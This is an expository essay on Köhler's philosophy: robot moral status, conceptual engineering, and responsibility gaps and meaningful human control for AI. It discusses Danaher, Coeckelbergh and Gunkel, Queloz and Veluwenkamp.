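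Still, his account probably holds even without close supervision. His own examples of animals that people use as instruments include cats, which catch mice at night with nobody watching. When people can't supervise each action, they have to set limits beforehand, and letting an agent spend money unwatched is itself a choice to take a risk. The account would face a problem only if nobody could set such limits or judge the risk, and then connecting the agent to a bank account would usually be reckless.

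### Can robots matter if we don't know whether they have minds?

In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler remarks that the interests of the child in the bank robbery matter morally, while current AI systems probably have no interests that do. In *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, Köhler (2023) asks how we could decide whether robots have moral status. An entity has moral status if it or its interests matter morally for its own sake. On the orthodox view, only entities that can have mental states, or belong to a kind that can, have moral status. To apply this view to robots, we need to know what it takes to have a mind, and whether behaviour that is good evidence of a mind in people is also good evidence of one in robots.

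Köhler calls theories of robots' moral status "minimalist" if they try to avoid the question of whether robots have minds. Such a theory needs a sufficient condition for granting moral status that we can check without knowing whether the robot has a mind. It must also give plausible results in particular cases without relying on claims about minds. Köhler considers two minimalist theories and sets aside any that would give moral status to many things that plainly lack it.

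The first is Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", which holds that if a robot behaves roughly like a being that has moral status, we should grant it the same status, whatever goes on inside it. Köhler tests this with two thought experiments from the philosopher Ned Block. A person can receive only finitely many distinguishable inputs in her life, so in principle someone could list them all with her responses and put the list on a chip. The chip controls a creature, her "Blockhead" twin, that behaves just as she does. But if a boulder were about to crush one of them, we should clearly save the person rather than the twin.

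Danaher can explain this because he counts the workings of the brain as behaviour, and nothing inside Blockhead works like a brain. But his theory then grants moral status to exactly the entities that functionalists count as having minds. Functionalists define mental states by their relations to inputs, outputs and one another.

In the other thought experiment, the Global Brain, everyone on Earth acts as one neuron by phoning other people, following a list of instructions. Together they control a robot body that behaves like a human being. If we had to choose between shutting this system down and killing a person, most of us would shut it down without hesitation, because we think it has no mind. But if functionalists persuaded us that it has a mind like ours, we would face a dilemma. Our view of its moral status therefore depends on what we think about its mind.

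Köhler adds that some philosophers think mental states depend on evolutionary history. If they are right, the android Data in *Star Trek* has no mental states however well he performs, and Danaher's theory wrongly implies that he has moral status. Danaher therefore has to assume that these philosophers are wrong. Danaher could instead say that performance is only fallible evidence of moral status, but defenders of the orthodox view can say that too.

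The second theory comes from Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who think moral status depends on how an entity appears to us when we interact with it. Köhler compares this to the view that things are red because they look red to certain observers in certain conditions. He reads the theory as saying that an entity has moral status if it makes the right observers, in the right conditions, feel the kind of concern or respect we feel for beings that matter, though he admits this may not be their official view.

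He tests this against an experiment on children aged nine to fifteen. Each spent about fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which chatted, played a game and asked for a hug. An adult then ordered it into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. A person in another room was controlling it. Köhler thinks that in the child's place we would feel for Robovie, but would stop thinking it mattered once we learned how it worked. It would be odd to say that Robovie had moral status until someone showed us the remote control. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel should therefore count our responses only when we aren't seeing a mind where there is none. But to apply this condition, they have to say which things have minds.

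The experiment supports only part of this argument. Köhler describes it as a test of how children relate to the robot, and the claim that we would change our judgement is his own. He also says that the feeling lingers in people who know the truth. If Coeckelbergh and Gunkel insisted that this feeling is what counts, they would have to accept that a remote-controlled puppet has moral status.

A critic might say Köhler begs the question by assuming that only things with minds can matter. He replies that he only asks minimalists to explain why our judgements about minds and moral status go together in these cases. Mindless things could still matter, and we may feel a different kind of moral regard for a magnificent oak. But he thinks what we feel for robots comes from our tendency to see minds in them. This answers the objection, although his argument still relies on our intuitions about a few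 strange cases. Minimalists could dismiss these intuitions as bias, but Köhler says they would need good reasons to do so.

He argues that the two most promising minimalist theories fail to avoid questions about minds, and that other theories will probably fail too unless they radically change our views about what matters. He doesn't argue that robots lack moral status or that the orthodox view is true.

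Even on the main orthodox theories, having some mental states isn't enough for moral status; a robot would need something more specific, such as consciousness, preferences or higher cognitive capacities. In *Instrumental Robots* Köhler assumed a functionalist account on which AlphaGo Zero already has states that represent the board and aim at winning. If preferences are enough, such a program may come uncomfortably close to having moral status. The 2023 paper doesn't settle which of these theories is right, so it leaves open what we should look for in a robot.

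## Why does he want to improve the concepts used to discuss AI?

Köhler thinks that some disputes about AI last because people mean different things by the same words. He thinks that finding out what the words ordinarily mean wouldn't end these disputes, and that we should instead ask what the words ought to mean. In *Engineering concepts*, a post on the Frankfurt School's blog, Köhler (2024) gives two examples of improving a word's meaning. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto, because the new meaning allowed more precise descriptions and better theories. Reasons for a change can also be moral. "Marriage" traditionally covered only unions between men and women, which contributed to discrimination against same-sex couples, and Köhler counts this as a reason to widen the word's meaning.

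### From "democracy" to "responsibility"

Himmelreich and Köhler (2022) applied conceptual engineering to the responsibility gap in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*. They explain the method with the word "democracy". Suppose the best account of how people use the word is that it means a group does what most of its members want. People also tend to respect a decision more, and to presume it is legitimate, if they think it is democratic. We can therefore ask which meaning would best fit the importance democracy has for us, and the answer may not be majority rule.

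We might even choose a meaning because it exposes a problem. If we defined "democracy" to require social and economic equality, the United States wouldn't be one, and saying so would make clear that something was wrong there. Himmelreich and Köhler take this strategy from Sally Haslanger, who proposed that "woman" should refer to members of an oppressed group.

Their argument about AI has four steps:

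1. Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on what "responsibility" and related words such as "control" mean.
2. These concepts are imprecise, and we can make them precise in several ways.
3. What they mean at present doesn't settle what they ought to mean.
4. So we should ask what the concept of responsibility ought to do for us, and which version does it best.

To support the first step, they draw a flowchart of the debate. It begins with whether responsibility requires moral agency and whether machines have it. If machines can't be responsible, the next question is whether people must control a machine to be responsible for what it does, and what sort of control they need. On a strong conception, you control a machine only to the extent that it responds to your plans and operations, so a machine that acts on its own can be outside your control. Every route to an answer includes at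 least one question about what a concept contains, which is their test for calling a dispute conceptual.

Almost any dispute that involves a vague word would pass this test, including many that we settle by looking at the facts. The argument needs the stronger claim that the two sides disagree mainly about meaning. This is plausible for Sparrow and Nyholm. Both accept that users can't fully control or predict certain machines, but only Sparrow concludes that the users aren't responsible.

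The third step is aimed at philosophers who would look for the meaning that best fits how we use the word. Himmelreich and Köhler reply that we have no special reason to keep using it that way, especially if another meaning would avoid a serious problem. They give three reasons why gaps are a serious problem. Most people feel that someone should be responsible for harm done by things that people design, sell and profit from. Officials have to be accountable for public decisions, and they increasingly use AI to make them. And people who mistrust AI may be slow to adopt systems that would, for example, make traffic safer.

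### What is the concept of responsibility for?

As a first proposal, Himmelreich and Köhler list six functions of the concept of responsibility. They then compare two versions of the concept. Matthias and Sparrow require strong control, which creates responsibility gaps. Nyholm thinks it can be enough for people to start, supervise and manage what the machine does, which closes the gaps.

| Function | What the concept lets us do | Why supervision might be enough |
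|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Judge people by what we can attribute to them | We already judge people for habits and oversights that they don't strongly control |
| Answerability | Decide who has to explain and justify what happened | Supervisors already have to answer for what they supervise |
| Communicative-educational | Express moral norms and teach people to follow them | Users and designers can pass the lesson on by retraining the machine |
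| Desert | Decide what blame, punishment or reward people deserve | An adult who starts a bank robbery deserves blame for harm done by a child who helps |
| Incentive | Give people reasons to behave well | Whoever trains the machine can best change what it does |
| Compensatory | Decide who pays for damage | People can owe money for damage they didn't control, as when their tree falls on a neighbour's car |

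They conclude that the version with gaps isn't the better one. The case is strongest for answerability and compensation, which clearly don't require strong control. Incentives are less straightforward, because the owner of a self-driving car doesn't usually train it, so the incentive should often target the manufacturer. The educational function is also awkward, because a user who retrains a machine after an accident makes it safer but doesn't bring it into the moral community, which is much of what this function is supposed to involve.

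Desert is the hardest. Besides the bank robbery, Himmelreich and Köhler imagine a useless machine with a button that has a small chance of killing someone when pressed. Someone who presses it and kills a person deserves blame, even though she had no strong control over the result. But she and the bank robber both did something plainly wrong, whereas in the worrying cases careful people had good reason to use a well-tested system. Himmelreich and Köhler add that we may need to revise the concept of desert as well, which is why they call their approach "infectious". This is consistent, but if we can revise desert whenever it conflicts with a proposed concept of responsibility, it is no longer much of a test of that concept.

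They also discuss only control, not whether responsibility requires foresight. Nobody could have foreseen the harm in the case they start from, so someone who thinks responsibility requires foresight will still find a gap there after replacing control with supervision.

### A change from "Instrumental Robots"

In a 2022 paper, Himmelreich and Köhler say that we should set aside the question of whether there are responsibility gaps. Two years earlier, Köhler had tried to answer that question by extending to AI the norms that people already follow when they use animals. By the standards of the 2022 paper, his earlier argument shows at most that one way of understanding responsibility leaves no gap. We would still have to ask whether we ought to understand responsibility that way.

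The two papers are consistent. The norms about animals may be good and serve all six functions, and Köhler could defend them on that basis. But he no longer thinks it is enough that we have them. The 2022 paper groups his earlier article with Nyholm's, among views on which responsibility requires something like supervision or collaboration instead of control, even though much of his earlier article argues against the idea of collaboration.

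### Which functions count?

People can use a concept for bad purposes as well as good ones. A concept of marriage, for example, can help a society organise family life and also exclude people. Conceptual engineers who want to improve a concept by attending to its function therefore need to know which of its effects count as part of that function.

Köhler was already working on a version of this question in the philosophy of language. His paper *What is (Neo-)Pragmatists' Function?* appeared online in March 2022, a month before a journal accepted his paper with Himmelreich, and in print in 2023. Neo-pragmatists explain what words mean by what we do with them, rather than by what they stand for. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Köhler argues that the usual accounts of function don't suit this approach. He proposes that a term's function is whatever it lets us do that makes our tradition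 of using it rational, so an effect that a word merely happens to have wouldn't count.

In *Conceptual Engineering*, published in the journal *Mind*, Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024) make the reasons for using a concept central. Herman Veluwenkamp is a philosopher at the University of Groningen. On their account, a concept has the normative function of producing some effect if and only if:

1. Using the concept has this effect in the relevant circumstances.
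2. People have good reason to use the concept because it does.

The reason for having a concept may be moral, or it may be that the concept helps us understand the world or live well. This is different from a reason to use the concept on a particular occasion.

They reject two older accounts of function. On the first, a concept's function is the effect that explains why people still use it. On the second, its function is what it contributes to a larger system. A concept can have a function in either sense even if nobody should use it, since a bad concept might survive because of its bad effects.

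Their closest rival is Queloz (2022), who in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* asks why people should let a new or revised concept guide their thinking. Greater precision or consistency isn't enough, since a more consistent concept of a person would be no improvement if it allowed killing infants. Queloz answers that a concept should serve people's own concerns, as long as they would endorse these concerns on reflection.

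Köhler and Veluwenkamp imagine a community whose concept of marriage excludes same-sex couples. There is decisive reason to change it, but the change would serve none of one group's concerns, even on reflection. They think the community should change the concept anyway, because people can be blind to good reasons.

Queloz worries that if we can't offer people reasons they accept, we can only coerce or manipulate them. Köhler and Veluwenkamp reply with a comparison to taxes. A government doesn't have to justify each tax to every citizen on that citizen's own terms, as long as it can justify the procedure for setting taxes. They conclude that conceptual engineers need to think about institutions. This works for "marriage", which the law can define, and for "planet", which astronomers could vote on. But no institution decides what people mean by "responsible", so the reply leaves the worry largely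 unanswered for the concept that matters most in Köhler's work on AI.

A concept can have several normative functions, and they think we should mainly engineer for the most important one. They compare this to designing a knife for cutting food. That purpose guides the design, but the maker may still leave the knife less sharp so that children can use it safely, and mustn't make it from toxic material. The best design can also vary with circumstances. They suggest, for example, that people might need a concept of responsibility that leaves no gaps once AI is widespread, though a different one might have suited them better before.

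The two *Synthese* articles from 2025 on Köhler's PhilPeople profile continue this work. The University of Groningen lists them among Veluwenkamp's publications too, so he and Köhler almost certainly wrote them together. "Conceptual ethics and the ethics of implementation" argues that people often confuse questions about which concepts we ought to use with questions about the ethics of putting them into use. In the marriage example, the community could be right to want the new concept and still be wrong to manipulate people into adopting it.

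"Proper foundations for conceptual ethics" responds to Queloz's book *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025). Queloz argues that our reasons for using concepts come from our needs, and that we sometimes need concepts that are vague or conflict with one another. Köhler and Veluwenkamp call his account the most developed to date, but their title suggests that they want a different foundation. Given their earlier article, they presumably want to base conceptual ethics on reasons that hold whatever people care about.

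### Where this meets his metaethics

Köhler was interested in revising concepts before he wrote about AI. "Revolutionary Expressivism" proposed revising moral thought. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, he and Ridge also explored questions of method about "reforming definitions generally". In 2019 he reviewed Matti Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts*.

He draws one link with metaethics himself in the *Mind* article. Internalists about reasons think a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve something she already cares about. If internalism is right, Köhler and Veluwenkamp would pick out the same functions as Queloz. They think it is false of our reasons for using concepts, because it gives the wrong result for people with perverse motives, but they leave the question open for further work.

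They don't discuss expressivism in that article, though it is relevant. The claim that we have good reason to use a concept is a normative judgement, and Köhler denies that such judgements get their content by tracking a property. He can still say that the reasons don't depend on anyone's concerns, since he can treat this as another normative claim. So his two views are compatible, but someone who rejects expressivism could accept normative functions just as easily.

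His work on neo-pragmatism is closer to expressivism. Its references on PhilArchive include an article by Michael Williams on whether pragmatists are entitled to their sympathy for expressivist views. His paper with Himmelreich takes a similar approach, though they don't make the comparison themselves. They introduce responsibility as the concept we use to regulate blame, apology and related responses, without first saying what property it stands for.

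A concept's function is also different from its conceptual role. Part of the role of "responsible" is that judging someone responsible for harm inclines us to blame her. If the practice of blaming makes people more careful, that is an effect of having the concept, and so may be its function.

### Changing the subject

The best-known objection to revising concepts, made by P. F. Strawson, is that it changes the subject. If people ask whether anyone is responsible for a death and a philosopher answers using a new meaning of "responsible", she seems to have answered a different question.

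Köhler and Veluwenkamp reply that a new concept must keep whatever made the old one important. In their example, it would be pointless to redefine "free will" so that it can exist in a world where earlier events determine everything, if the new concept had nothing to do with why people were worried. But if it preserves what mattered, they think it is irrelevant whether we are strictly talking about the same thing. This is a demanding test for a new concept of responsibility. For example, a concept that only settles who pays won't satisfy accident victims who want to know whether anyone deserves blame.

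Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, say that conceptual engineers in this field typically aim to preserve a concept's function as technology changes, rather than to improve how well the concept performs it. Köhler's work on responsibility fits this description fairly well. He takes the six functions from existing theories of responsibility and asks whether a concept without gaps could still serve them.

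A related complaint is that this defines the problem away. Himmelreich and Köhler say that, other things being equal, a concept without gaps is strictly preferable because gaps are bad. But much of the harm from gaps is practical, and officials won't become more accountable just because philosophers use a weaker concept of control. Himmelreich and Köhler accept part of this, since they say developers also have to build and deploy AI in ways that meet the requirements of responsibility.

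Their own example of "democracy", a concept that was useful because it showed that a country fell short, suggests a further problem. A demanding concept of responsibility might likewise be useful by showing that an army shouldn't use a weapon that nobody properly controls. Himmelreich and Köhler would have to weigh this against the benefits of closing the gap, but their comparison doesn't include it.

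Other critics doubt that we can identify functions well enough to use them. Jared Riggs argued in 2021 that people usually have no idea why a concept has survived or what it contributes to a larger system, so their disagreements about how to use a word can't be about its function in either sense. Köhler and Veluwenkamp agree, but they think people do have ideas about what important things a concept lets them do. When a couple argue about whether an emotional affair is cheating, both know roughly that the word marks something as undermining a special relationship, but they disagree about whether the affair does that.

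This is convincing for cheating. Responsibility is more difficult because it has at least six functions, and someone has to decide which matters most. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) argue in *Normative Standards and the Epistemology of Conceptual Ethics* that asking which concepts we ought to use is itself a normative inquiry, so it faces the same difficulties as finding out what we ought to do and may make a dispute harder to settle. Köhler and Veluwenkamp assume that we can discover reasons for using particular concepts by the usual methods of ethics. Even so, people who disagree about whether a careful engineer deserves blame will probably also disagree about how much the desert function matters. The method clarifies what they disagree about but won't necessarily help them agree.

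### Control, data and two kinds of gap

Köhler's later work extends the method to other concepts. *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering* (2024), a journal's special-issue editorial that he co-wrote with Veluwenkamp, Hopster and others, says that technologies such as AI and genetic engineering disrupt our concepts as well as our practices.

"Control" is one such concept. Researchers, public bodies and companies agree that people should always keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems, but they don't agree on what this means. According to TU Delft, a handbook on the subject, edited by Giulio Mecacci and five others, brings together philosophy, law and engineering without defending any one notion of it. Veluwenkamp had also worked on the idea from the engineering side. He and twelve colleagues wrote *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti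 et al., 2023), which proposes properties that developers can act on.

Köhler, Mecacci and Veluwenkamp discuss the concept of control in "Responsibly Engineering Control" (2025). If controlling a machine means being able to intervene directly in whatever it does, the more it does on its own, the less anyone controls it. Under the 2022 method, the question is whether a concept of control that doesn't require this ability could still serve our purposes, above all helping us decide who is responsible. If a new concept didn't have to pass this test, a company could meet a demand for human control by weakening the definition of control without changing the machine.

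In *Good classification matters*, Köhler (2025) argues that data scientists are conceptual engineers too, because they have to choose how to classify things at every stage of their work. Suppose a bank wants a model that predicts which borrowers will default. Someone has to decide whether a borrower counts as defaulting after missing one payment or only after missing three, and the choice may affect who gets a loan. The bank also has to ask what the category is for and whom its use might treat unfairly, so the more accurate model isn't automatically the better one.

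Köhler also suggests that machine learning offers new ways to engineer concepts. This could mean that a team can shape a category by choosing and labelling a model's training examples, without writing down a definition. If so, data scientists may revise concepts without noticing, and Köhler's method would at least give them questions to ask.

Veluwenkamp has since applied the method to the concept of a responsibility gap itself. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the concept is defective and that we should replace it with two more precise ones. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, as with the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. A control misalignment occurs when control is wrongly distributed. This might happen if the only person able to stop a machine has no time to react, while the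 company that could have slowed it down has left the decision to her.

The proposal is useful because the two problems call for different remedies. Better records would help investigators find out who is to blame, but they wouldn't give anyone more control. However, neither new concept covers the gaps that Matthias and Sparrow had in mind. If Köhler is right that these are accidents or someone's recklessness, we lose little by giving up the old concept, but anyone who thinks genuine gaps exist will still want a word for them.
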